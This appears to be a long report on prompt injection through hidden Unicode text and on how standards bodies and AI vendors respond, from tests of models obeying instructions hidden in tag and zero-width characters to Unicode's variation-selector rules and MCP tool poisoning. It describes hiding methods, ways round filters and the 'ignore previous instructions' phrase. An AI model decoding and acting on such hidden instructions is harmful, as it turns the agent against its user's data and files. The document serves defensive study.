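*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) reports a larger test on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a visible correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. He hid the instruction in either tag characters or zero-width characters, and varied how much the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) revealed about the method. He repeated each test at least three times, with and without a tool that let the model run Python code, and graded 8,308 answers. The table gives the share that followed the hidden instruction.

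| Model | Without code tool | With code tool | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The last two columns combine the runs with and without the tool. The tool made the largest difference because a model that can run code can convert the characters exactly instead of guessing. That matters for coding agents, which nearly always have such a tool.

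The high rates also depended on hints. With the tool and an explanation of the encoding, the most susceptible models followed the hidden instruction in 98–100% of cases. With no hint, at most 1.1% of answers followed it without the tool and up to 11% with it. An attacker who controls only a web page cannot edit the system prompt, so Graves treats the results with hints as a measure of what models can decode, and those without hints as a measure of how susceptible models are to the attack. When hints were given, the system prompt stated that there was a hidden instruction, so a model that followed it was arguably doing what its operator seemed to want.

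The low figures may understate the danger, however. In attacks on both Amp and Amazon Q, Rehberger found that a short visible phrase before the hidden text made the attack more reliable, and anyone who writes a web page can add such a phrase. He also targeted particular products and could adjust his attacks until they worked, whereas Graves tried only two wordings of the hidden instruction.

Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions lowered obedience in Claude Opus 4 (from 32.0% to 23.9%) and GPT-5.2 (from 11.8% to 6.1%), probably because they had been trained to resist that phrase. In Claude Sonnet 4 it raised obedience from 43.7% to 59.6%, so a developer cannot assume that a defence trained into one model exists in a related model.

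Graves concludes that each company's models favour a different encoding and suggests that their tokenizers differ. The evidence for this pattern is weak, since Claude Haiku 4.5 followed instructions hidden in zero-width characters slightly more often than those in tags, and GPT-4o-mini followed almost none. If, as Rehberger reports, OpenAI removes tag characters before the model processes them, that would be a simpler explanation for its models' near-zero results for tags. GPT-5.2's 20.6% result for zero-width characters would then show that a filter covering only one Unicode block lets other hidden text through.

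FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports a January 2026 test of six assistants using text hidden in an emoji. Gemini followed the hidden text at once and Grok on the second attempt, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not. This was a spot check without repeated trials. DeepSeek had been vulnerable to tag characters a few months earlier, so an assistant that resists one method may not resist another.

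None of these tests covers the models that the companies have released since March 2026. More capable models decode hidden text better, as Rehberger observed when Gemini 2.5 replaced earlier versions, but companies can also train them to refuse it or filter it out. Old percentages are therefore a poor guide to a new model, and developers need to rerun the test whenever they change models, on the interface they use.

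### What a filter closes and what it leaves open

Removing tag characters, which people cannot see, gives the reviewer of a skill file the same text as the model, so an attacker has to write the instruction where someone might notice it. Removal does little harm except to flag emoji that use these characters. Rehberger scanned OpenAI's skills and those on OpenClaw's public hub for invisible characters and found only emoji and a few test cases for security scanners. His scanner raises an alarm at more than ten tags in a row, so a Scottish flag, which has six, does not trigger it.

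Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* showed in 2025 that other invisible characters can also carry text. Most models do not read these characters directly, but a model with a code tool can decode them, as GPT-5.2 did. A filter cannot delete them all, because Indic scripts and many emoji need joiners. Graves recommends looking instead for the long, patterned runs that hidden text requires.

Hidden text also has honest uses. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) considers tag characters as a way for teachers to mark an assignment, so that a student who pastes it into a chatbot also pastes the hidden part. A service that filters out tag characters would block this use as well as attacks. The paper is one of the two that call the tag block deprecated.

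Attackers can also hide text made of ordinary characters, which a rule about code points would let through. In July 2025 researchers at 0din made Gemini issue a false security alert by hiding instructions in an email as white text on a white background, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation reveals Google Gemini for Workspace flaw*. In March 2026 Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* described a link that filled Claude's chat box with text inside HTML tags. The box did not display this text, but the model received it. Anthropic has fixed that flaw.

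None of this prevents prompt injection through visible text. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists the flaws that Rehberger published almost daily in August 2025. In several, an agent read ordinary text and then leaked data through an image URL or rewrote its own settings. Microsoft's fix for Copilot had left the same problem, since an email could still give the assistant instructions in plain English.

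## The Unicode Consortium's 2025 and 2026 decisions on data hidden in plain text

Attackers hide data in text, but some organisations that label AI-generated content also want to do this, so that the label stays attached when someone copies the text into another program. Between October 2025 and July 2026 the Unicode Technical Committee considered two such schemes. It rejected the idea behind the first, and in response to the second it changed the conformance rules of the Unicode Standard.

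### A proposal for two new characters

The committee met from 27 to 29 October 2025, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 185* (2025). One document before it proposed two control characters for declaring AI involvement within plain text. The committee's script experts considered this higher-level markup, which belongs in a format such as HTML instead of in the text itself, and recalled the failure of earlier language tags and annotation characters.

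The committee generally agreed. Constable and Hadley record that it asked Deborah Anderson to draft a public explanation of the problems with exchanging metadata through invisible control characters. The idea was easy to reject because nobody can use a new character until the Consortium encodes it, whereas the second scheme used existing characters.

### How C2PA put a provenance record into plain text

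The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for Content Credentials, which are signed records, called manifests, of where a picture, video or document came from. An image file can store a manifest alongside the picture, but a plain text file contains only characters.

In January 2026 Constable and Hadley told the committee that C2PA had found a way around this. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, and a byte has 256 possible values, so C2PA writes each byte of the manifest as one selector. A 1,000-byte manifest becomes 1,000 invisible characters, which add nearly 4,000 bytes to the file because each selector takes three or four bytes in UTF-8. The attackers behind Glassworm had hidden their program in runs of the same characters.

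C2PA chose variation selectors because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" and are also valid Unicode characters. Software that does not support them shows nothing, and they survive copying and pasting. Private-use characters were less convenient because they are not default ignorable, so many programs would show boxes or blanks. Tag characters were also less convenient because there are only 97, too few to assign one to each byte value.

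Constable and Hadley conceded that the October objections would probably not have been an adequate reply if C2PA had asked for advice. The script experts were concerned about disrupting searching and the shaping of letters, and C2PA recommends placing the manifest where it is unlikely to disrupt either.

### The pressure from the EU's AI Act

Constable and Hadley suggested that European law might explain C2PA's urgency. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, due to apply from August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

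Constable and Hadley warned that regulators might expect a label even in a .txt file. People who work on Unicode might assume that, for text, the duty applies only to formats with room for metadata, such as PDF and HTML. The EU's AI Office was drawing up a code of practice for Article 50 with help from several companies, including full members of the Consortium. Microsoft, at least, intended to argue that plain text should be out of scope.

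By July 2026 the AI Office had developed its code, and Constable described it to the committee. According to the Unicode Consortium's draft minutes, the code explicitly states that plain text cannot carry embedded metadata and requires providers to watermark longer free-form text through its visible characters instead. The example in the minutes is SynthID-Text, a Google method that steers a model's choice of words into a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise.

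Microsoft's position therefore prevailed for metadata but not for plain text as a whole, because longer texts still need a watermark. The code also removed the main legal reason for C2PA's scheme, but Roozbeh Pournader reported that some users of C2PA's specifications wanted to mark plain text even where the Act does not require it.

### Whether the scheme broke the rules

Constable and Hadley judged that C2PA used valid characters in a non-conformant way. The Unicode Standard's conformance chapter makes the rules for variation selectors in section 23.4 binding. Those rules allow a selector only as the second character in a two-character sequence, where it specifies the shape of the first. A run of 1,000 selectors that encodes the bytes of a manifest meets neither condition.

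The two-character rule already existed in 2020, when a Unicode Consortium document quoted the standard's requirement that a base be "followed by a single variation selector character". But section 23.4 did not mention conformance, and the Unicode Consortium put the rule in the conformance chapter of version 17.0 only as a note under the definition of another term. The same chapter defines a "higher-level protocol" as any agreement on the interpretation of characters that goes beyond the standard, and an engineer could easily have taken C2PA's specification for one.

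C2PA considered its use conformant. Its representative attended the committee's January meeting in Sunnyvale, and Markus Scherer, who chairs the working group on properties and algorithms, later recalled that this interpretation led to the changes in Unicode 18.0. Constable and Hadley had the better reading, since an agreement about characters cannot override a binding rule about them. Even so, the standard needed clearer wording, because specialists could read it in opposite ways.

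According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026), the committee discussed the scheme at length, including its fragility, security and conformance. Participants noted that text with embedded metadata is inherently structured data, and acknowledged deficiencies in the standard's language. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA, with Leonard Rosenthol as liaison officer. It asked Pournader to clarify which uses of variation selectors do not conform, and Asmus Freytag to better explain how plain text differs from text that serves as the source of a structured document.

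### What the March proposal defined

Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed formal definitions on 16 March. A variation sequence would be exactly two characters, a variation base followed by a variation selector. The base must be a visible character or a space, and it must meet four conditions:

- It is not itself a variation selector.
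- Normalization does not reorder it.
- Normalization does not split it.
- Normalization does not merge it into the character before it.

The last three conditions keep normalization from separating a selector from its base. The single character é, for example, cannot be a base, because NFD would split it into an e and an accent, and the selector would then follow the accent instead of the e.

A variation sequence has an effect only if the Consortium lists it. One list contains standardized sequences, such as those for variants of mathematical symbols; another contains emoji sequences; and a third contains registered variants of Chinese characters. If a sequence is on none of these lists, software must display the base character as usual and hide the selector. This is for compatibility, because a later version of Unicode may give the sequence a meaning, and older software should still show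 a sensible result.

A selector outside any sequence is a different case, as in Freytag and colleagues' example of a capital A followed by the second variation selector (VS2) and then the first (VS1).

| Stored character | How the rules apply | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| A (U+0041) | Qualifies as a variation base | A |
| VS2 (U+FE01) | Forms a variation sequence with A, but no list contains that sequence | Nothing |
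| VS1 (U+FE00) | Follows VS2, which is a selector and so cannot be a base; VS1 is "misplaced" | A missing glyph |

A missing glyph is the box or similar mark that a program draws for a character it cannot display. The reader would see an A followed by a box. The other examples are a selector after a carriage return and a selector before an A, with no base before the selector.

Text may still contain many selectors, as long as each has its own base. For example, the Burmese letter ka and a selector form one valid sequence, and a vowel sign and another selector after them form a second. At most the first of the 1,000 selectors in C2PA's manifest could belong to a sequence, so a program that followed the proposal would draw at least 999 boxes.

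Freytag and colleagues also extended the idea of misplacement to other default ignorable characters.

| Character | When it is misplaced |
|---|---|
| Variation selector | Outside a variation sequence |
| Tag character | Outside a valid emoji tag sequence, such as the Scottish flag |
| Any default ignorable character except a tag | Almost always, if it directly follows an identical one |
| Filler for Hangul, the Korean script | Not next to a real Hangul character |
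| Control that begins or ends a musical feature | Not next to a visible musical symbol |
| Shorthand control | Not next to a character of the Duployan shorthand script |
| Combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) | Not between letters or combining marks |
| Unassigned or deprecated default ignorable character | Everywhere |

Under the proposal, a conforming program should show a misplaced character as a missing glyph rather than interpret or ignore it. Freytag and colleagues gave security as the reason. Misplaced characters can hide information from users, and attackers can use them for spoofing and for "cross-prompt injection", in which instructions reach an AI system through a document or other outside content. Showing them as missing glyphs would not stop a model from reading hidden text, but a person who checked the document first would see that something was there.

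The definitions still allow an attacker to hide data from a reader by putting one variation selector after each visible letter instead of many in a row. Each letter and its selector form a valid but unlisted sequence, and software that follows the compatibility rule hides the selector. A page of 2,000 unaccented letters could carry 2,000 hidden bytes without displaying any boxes. The list also has no rule for a lone joiner or non-joiner between Latin letters, so "admin" with one hidden non-joiner would look unchanged.

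### What the committee accepted in April

Scherer presented a revised proposal at the committee's Berkeley meeting from 21 to 23 April. Much of the discussion was about terminology. Constable pointed out that variants of Chinese characters enter their list by registration, without a committee decision, so the word "assigned" needed explaining. Pournader asked whether Mongolian variants counted as standardized, and Ken Whistler replied that they did under the definitions, which the committee could still change to match existing software.

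Mark Davis and Constable disagreed about scope. Davis wanted stronger language on making misplaced selectors visible, and further recommendations on tag characters. Constable replied that the discussion had begun with an attempt to store metadata in variation selectors and a misunderstanding about whether that conformed to the standard. He regarded the wider danger from misplaced invisible characters as a separate issue. Davis called that issue highly important, and Constable agreed but considered it more complicated.

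According to the Unicode Consortium's minutes, Scherer said earlier drafts had been stronger, more specific and broader, but the working group could not agree on them because of many problematic edge cases. The March list still contained some problematic edge cases. Its rule on repeated characters holds only "almost always", although Freytag and colleagues wanted clear-cut, easily tested criteria. The Consortium has set aside 4,096 code points for default ignorable characters so that older software will hide new ones, and the list's rule on unassigned characters conflicts with that purpose. One public commenter also objected that the proposal was too strict about shorthand controls.

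The committee adopted a narrower version as consensus 187-C42. It accepted formal definitions of a variation selector, a variation base, a variation sequence and the types of sequence. It also approved updated guidance on the abuse of default ignorable characters "in general, but Variation Selectors in particular". The decision does not include the formal definition of misplaced default ignorable characters of every kind that the March proposal had requested. The instruction to Whistler, who was to edit the text, mentions new behaviour only for misplaced variation selectors.

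Constable's reasoning suited the question C2PA had raised. The committee could settle the status of variation selectors by making an existing rule explicit, whereas the other characters needed new rules, each with its own exceptions. But the committee postponed the rule for tag characters, which had the strongest evidence of harm. Public attacks on chatbots and coding agents had mostly used them, and their rule is one of the simplest on the March list because flags are their only approved use.

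### The wording in Unicode 18.0

The Unicode Consortium released the new text for public review in May, in section 3.6.2 of the draft standard, with related changes to the sections on security (5.20) and variation selectors (23.4). It explained that earlier versions had not been "completely clear" about variation sequences and conformance.

In July, after the public review, the committee went further than in April. It agreed to add notes to section 3.6.2 clarifying that a program does not conform if it interprets a misplaced selector, or an unlisted variation sequence, in any way that the Unicode Standard does not permit. The rule on unlisted sequences covers the scattered selectors that the March definitions had allowed to stay invisible, so C2PA could not make its scheme conform by attaching one byte to each visible letter. Attackers can still hide data this way, since they have no reason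 to care about conformance.

The notes apply to interpretation, so a program that decodes the manifest is at fault, but one that only stores or forwards the text is not. Read literally, the notes also apply to a chatbot that decodes a sentence hidden in variation selectors and acts on it. Nobody enforces the notes, because the Consortium does not test products.

The Consortium published version 18.0 on 16 September. A July draft of the release notes, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), lists the new definitions and requirements for variation selectors as the version's only conformance change. The process took less than eleven months from the meeting in Cupertino to publication. The IETF, by comparison, debated the Arabic letter U+08A1 for years without resolving the general problem. The Consortium had an easier task because it was clarifying its own text and did not have to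 change any character.

### How C2PA and software makers have responded

The minutes of the April and July meetings mention no change to C2PA's specification. In July, Constable noted that C2PA makes clear that provenance metadata can be removed. He added that some techniques for marking plain text can also be used for attacks, particularly against language models, so developers might strip the marks as a security risk. Several AI companies already filter tag characters for this reason. A filter that deletes runs of variation selectors would also delete C2PA's manifests, because legitimate manifests and hidden programs look alike until they are decoded.

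The ease of removing the manifest weakens the scheme more than the conformance rule does. Anyone who wants to pass off AI-generated text as their own can delete the manifest, and a security filter may remove it from text whose author isn't hiding anything. A missing manifest therefore doesn't show where a text came from, though a surviving one can.

Constable also worried that other standards might adopt the practice. He had spoken to the chair of SC 2, the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 10646, the counterpart of the Unicode Standard. The chair was to raise the matter with other committees under SC 2's parent body, JTC 1, which handles information technology standards for ISO and the IEC.

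No browser or operating system is known to show misplaced variation selectors as missing glyphs. The Unicode Consortium's own help pages had recommended nearly the opposite of showing them this way. *Variation Sequences* advises making the selector invisible when a sequence is not valid, and *Display of Unsupported Characters* exempts default ignorable characters from the missing glyph. In December 2025 AmeroHan, a participant in a discussion of CSS, the language that controls web page layout, argued that a browser should space text as if an unsupported selector were not there.

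Following the new advice takes more than a new font. After the A in the worked example, a program has to hide one selector and show the next, so it must track which selectors belong to a base. A font with a visible shape for every selector would also put marks after ordinary emoji on any system that did not support them. Editors such as VS Code can outline variation selectors, but their main users are programmers, and people who paste documents into chatbots mostly use other software.

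Scherer told the July meeting that additional language was planned for tag characters and for default ignorable characters generally, but it is still pending. The committee scheduled its next meeting for 26 to 28 October, and Version 18.0 came out before then. Under the decisions taken for that version, a program can display nothing for a whole paragraph of tag characters without breaking any rule.

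## Which layers of AI input can be standardized

The Unicode Consortium's new rules deal with how software interprets and displays characters, but an AI agent's input passes through several other layers. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to summarize an email from a supplier. The application receives the email as a string of characters, which it may filter and normalize. A tokenizer turns the string into numbers, and labels mark who wrote each part. The model also receives descriptions of its tools, such as one for sending mail. Finally, the owner sees a summary and perhaps a request to approve an action.

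### Characters and normalization

A standard for accepted characters could list the invisible ones that an application must remove or make visible before text reaches the model. Several vendors already filter tag characters, but each does it differently. AWS found in its tests that models and the software around them, such as Java and Python, can interpret the same characters very differently. If one program ignores a character that the next one reads, hidden text can get past the first and reach the second. A common list would make that less likely.

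Software can test such a rule. A tester would put every listed character through the filter and compare the output with a published file of correct results, as developers already do for normalization. But the tester has to see the filter's output. If a company shows outsiders only the model's replies, they cannot tell whether the filter removed the characters or the model ignored them.

PRECIS, the IETF's rules for user names and nicknames, is the closest precedent, but its ban on nearly all default ignorable characters is too strict for email. It would damage the Scottish flag in the supplier's signature. An email filter would need exceptions by context, like those the Unicode Consortium drafted for misplaced characters. Even then, AWS warns that attackers could break hidden characters into pieces that a filter misses. The filter would still help, because the pieces would be visible and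 a person reading the email might notice them.

Normalization is easier to standardize because the forms and the test data already exist. NFC would give the two encodings of é the same tokens and do almost no harm. NFKC would do more damage because it would turn an order for 10³ screws into an order for 103. Neither form removes tag characters or turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin one, so the main benefit is that filters and models receive predictable text.

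The order of the steps matters more than the choice of normalization form. Software maps a domain name before checking its characters, and AI applications should likewise normalize input before checking it, because a change made after the check can bring back text the check removed. The application should also keep the original email, since a digital signature computed over it would not match the normalized copy.

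### Reserved tokens

The model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. Chat formats mark where each message begins and ends with reserved tokens, which are entries in the tokenizer's list that stand for a boundary instead of a piece of text. *ChatML vs Harmony*, a community comparison of two formats, describes ChatML, the older format, as having one token that opens a message, another that closes it, and three roles (system, user and assistant).

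OpenAI designed the Harmony format for its gpt-oss models. It adds a developer role and a token that separates each message's header from its content. The model must also assign each of its messages to a channel for reasoning, commentary or the final answer. OpenAI warns that the gpt-oss models do not work correctly without the format.

Developers write reserved tokens as short strings of ordinary characters. If such a string appears in the supplier's email, a poorly written application may convert it into the real token, and the model then receives a boundary that the application never set. A standard could require that text from outside never produce a reserved token. The tokenizer can instead encode the string as several ordinary tokens, so the agent can still summarise an email in which engineers discuss chat formats.

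This is probably the easiest rule to test. The tester puts every reserved string into an email, tokenizes it, and checks the resulting numbers for reserved ones, without running the model. Developers whose applications join the whole conversation into one string before tokenizing it would have to tokenize each message separately, because the joined string doesn't distinguish the application's own markers from copies in the email.

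The closest precedent for tokens that mark boundaries is the language tags of 1999, which had their own characters. Anyone could put those characters in a file, but a file cannot contain a token, so an application that controls its tokenizer can keep outsiders from setting boundaries.

The rule could identify tokens by a property instead of a fixed list, as IDNA2008 does for characters. A rule about "any token this tokenizer reserves" would apply to ChatML, Harmony and whatever replaces them.

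### Labels for who wrote what

Reserved tokens mark where a message begins and ends, and a role label identifies its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, links these roles to ranked levels of authority. The October 2025 edition defines six levels (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Source | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | A ban on helping with serious crimes |
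| System | OpenAI's rules and system messages | A rule for younger users |
| Developer | The company that built the application | "Answer only questions about the shop" |
| User | The person using it | The owner's request for a summary |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | The usual tone of an answer |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, attachments, images and the model's own earlier messages | The supplier's email |

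OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". The new edition lists manipulation by third parties as one of its main categories of risk.

Under the 2025 rules, the model collects the instructions in unquoted system, developer and user messages. It then sets aside any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one or that a later message at the same level replaces. The supplier's email reaches the model through a tool, so the model should report any request in the email rather than carry it out.

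The owner might instead paste the email into her own message, which would give its text her authority. OpenAI asks the model to infer where pasted text begins and to treat it as a quotation. In one of its examples, a user asks for a summary of a pasted article that ends with a request to search his mailbox and forward the results. The model should write the summary and ask whether he also wanted the search and forwarding. OpenAI advises developers to avoid the ambiguity by putting outside text in blocks marked as untrusted, or in a data format such as JSON.

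Software can check that an application labelled an email as tool output and did not copy it into a developer message. The check has to cover the application because the application sets the roles. A developer can send the model "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. To find out whether the model respects a correct label, testers can only run many trials and measure how often it does.

Labels also have to stay attached to text when it is stored. An agent might save a note from the supplier's email and read it back a month later, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. The 2026 edition has a new subsection on how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A standard could add a testable rule that stored text keeps its original label.

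A rule that outside text never has authority would keep agents from doing ordinary work. Coding agents are supposed to follow a project's instruction files, which reach them as tool output, and the owner may want her agent to do what the supplier asks. OpenAI therefore lets users delegate authority, explicitly or implicitly, and expects the model to judge how much they have delegated. An instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a file in a downloads folder, and a web page the agent happens to visit deserves none. These distinctions are sensible, but a conformance test cannot settle them.

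The nearest precedent for role labels is the Unicode Consortium's standard for source code, which keeps comments and instructions apart on screen. An editor enforces that separation with a fixed procedure, whereas a model has only learned to follow it.

### Tool descriptions

An agent can send the owner's reply only if it has been told about a tool for sending mail. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the de facto standard for connecting agents to such tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it expects. The application, or client, passes these details to the model, so the model reads text by the tool's supplier before it reads the email.

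*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July 2026, recommends that tool names have at most 128 characters and contain only ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. This resembles the old rule for domain names. It excludes the Cyrillic а, along with every name written in Hindi or Arabic, but still allows a capital I in place of a small l. Two servers may also offer tools with the same name, so MCP recommends that clients tell them apart, for example with a prefix for each server. The server's own name is not a safe prefix, because servers may choose any name for themselves.

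The rule on names is a SHOULD, meaning a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. MCP is stricter about names that go into web headers. They MUST NOT contain control characters, and a client using web connections MUST drop from its list any tool that breaks this rule. An AI protocol therefore already has a binding, testable rule about characters, but it protects the headers rather than the reader, and the optional title that people see on screen has no comparable limit.

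Tool descriptions are harder to standardize because the model needs their wording to choose a tool. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description carries malicious instructions, and found significant weaknesses, particularly in clients. A standard could require clients to remove invisible characters from descriptions and to ask the user again if a description changes after approval. Software could test whether clients do both, but users would then have to approve every routine update that changes a description.

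No such test can show that a description is true. MCP lets servers attach annotations to a tool, for example to indicate that it only reads data or that it can destroy something. Clients MUST treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first proposed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable".

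Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post on the project's blog, answers that annotations are hints. A client may skip a confirmation based on an annotation from a company's own server, but a server can describe a tool as read-only and still delete files. A tool with no annotations counts as potentially destructive by default, although clients vary in how strictly they apply this. Mozilla's list of trusted domains also relied on claims that could be wrong, as Verisign's mistaken assurance about .com showed.

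MCP also requires servers to "sanitize" what their tools return, which would include the supplier's email. *Tools* does not define "sanitize," so the developers of two servers could treat the same email differently and both claim to comply. A shared list of characters would let software test whether a server meets the requirement.

### What the user sees

The owner may get a chance to stop an agent before it sends or deletes anything. MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the user the call's inputs before making the call. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use and clearly indicate when it uses one, but it does not prescribe a particular interface. Model Context Protocol (2025), the November 2025 release, says that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but also says that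 the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

A standard could require that an approval screen show exactly what the application will send. Hidden characters would appear as visible marks, and directional controls in a file name could not rearrange the words around the name. Software could compare the screen with the stored text for each listed character. Parts of the rule would come from the Consortium's advice on misplaced characters and its advice to editors.

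Such a rule would clutter some legitimate text, such as a Persian name with a non-joiner, unless the software recognised normal spelling. The approvals themselves are a larger problem. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything. According to MCP's blog, many developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do little harm. In March 2026, no MCP client showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts, so users had to decide without even those hints.

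Browser address bars are the closest precedent for approval screens. Chrome's rule became workable once it hid names only for a specific reason. Approval screens will probably need similar restraint, asking for approval when an action is hard to undo but not when the AI reads an email.

### Instructions in plain words

All the rules so far cover things a committee can list, such as Unicode characters and a tokenizer's reserved tokens. But the supplier's email might contain the sentence "Please delete the old price list and use the attached one." An agent that deletes the file makes a serious mistake unless the owner told it to carry out the supplier's requests. The sentence is the same in both cases, so no test of the text alone can distinguish them.

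Domain names have a similar limit, since an address such as security-wellsfargo.com can mislead people even though it contains only permitted characters. But the registry or a court can take away a fraudulent domain, which nobody can do with a sentence.

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. In an SQL injection, someone types part of a command into a form that asks for a name, and a badly written program includes that text in the command it sends. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately so that the database never runs what the person typed.

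In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so a developer can keep them separate. A language model does not distinguish between them, because for the model there is "only ever 'next token'". He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He also warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

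He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than the person who tricks it into using them. Designers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the chance of confusion in a language model and the harm that results. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

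David C's argument shows that nothing in the design guarantees that a model will treat labelled text differently, but it does not prove that training must fail. A model that only predicts tokens can still learn to make this distinction, and labels do affect models' behaviour. The rule on reserved tokens is like a parameterised query until the model starts computing, after which the separation depends on training.

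### How well separation holds

Companies try to strengthen the separation between instructions and data by training models to prioritize instructions from users and developers over anything in the data, and by marking outside text. David C reports that Microsoft found some ways of marking data made injection harder, and that even enclosing outside text in XML tags can help. The effects vary by model. In Graves's tests, the same wording made one Claude model better at resisting hidden text and another worse.

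OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition keeps the same words. The Spec covers far more than the order of authority, so this admission does not show how well the models keep levels of authority separate. The March 2026 post on MCP's blog states more directly that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in a web page, email or calendar event.

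Companies have released more capable models since then, and some may resist much better. A pass mark set for one model may therefore mean little for the next. A standard would be more useful if it defined how to run the test and required companies to publish the result for each model and interface.

Architectural separation uses ordinary software, rather than the model's judgement, to restrict what the agent can do, so that a successful injection achieves little. David C cites two papers from 2025 as early work on this, one by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that compares architectures for different situations. He also repeats a principle from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

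In the email example, a stranger is not allowed to delete the shop's files, so an agent that has read a stranger's email is not allowed to delete them either. Software can test this by checking that the file tool is unavailable once the agent has read the email. The email's wording cannot change the outcome, as long as the software correctly identifies the sender and controls every tool.

OpenAI's 2025 edition proposed something similar for agents in general. The user and the agent would agree on a scope, and the system would store it as a record of the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. The platform could compare each action with the record. For the summary, the record would permit reading one email, with no spending and a deadline a few minutes away.

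Restricting one tool is not enough, because the danger comes from combining tools. MCP's blog uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. Users often combine tools from several MCP servers in one session, so a search tool that is harmless in one session may be dangerous in another. Annotations could help a client detect the combination and ask for approval, but the post recommends network controls or a sandbox when a guarantee is needed.

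Architectural separation reduces harm but doesn't make the summary reliable. An agent that can only write to the owner could still follow an instruction in the email to leave out a price rise. Separation is also less convenient. If the owner wants the agent to accept a delivery slot the supplier proposes, she has to approve it herself or give the supplier more authority than a stranger would have.

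### Partial rules and the pace of change

The IETF's experience with domain names suggests that partial rules will achieve little. IDNA2008 shortened the list of permitted characters, but this barely reduced spoofing because forgers had hardly needed the characters it dropped. Likewise, if a filter removes invisible characters, attackers can still write their instructions in visible text. A certificate for character filtering might also give buyers false confidence, and David C advises them to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

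Still, the case for partial rules is stronger for AI input than it was for domain names. Removing invisible text forces attackers to write something that a reader, a filter or a monitoring system can find. A rule on reserved tokens blocks one route of attack completely, with few drawbacks. David C himself recommends measures that only make an attack harder, as long as the system's design limits the damage when they fail.

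Another worry is that an early standard would freeze formats that are still changing. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes between the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions. The July revision removed the opening handshake between client and server, the sessions that linked one request to the next, and a notification that the November revision had introduced. Three other features are now deprecated, and MCP now requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. A standard that had copied the November message format would have been out of date before most companies had adopted it.

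OpenAI also changes its rules. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 edition lowered the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can explicitly override it. A standard that had fixed each rule's authority in 2025 would now contradict OpenAI's rules.

This worry applies much less to characters. Code points are permanent, so a rule about tag characters would have survived all these revisions. For tokens and labels, a standard can avoid most of the problem by specifying a result, such as "outside text never produces a reserved token", and leaving the format to vendors. IDNA2003's fixed tables show the drawback of fixing details in the standard itself. The parts of AI input that are ready for a standard are therefore mostly those that developers can test without querying a model.

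| Layer | Testable rule exists | Main cost | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted characters | Partly: Unicode has lists and draft rules by context, but AI vendors share no rule | Some flags, emoji and spellings, if the exceptions are poor | PRECIS |
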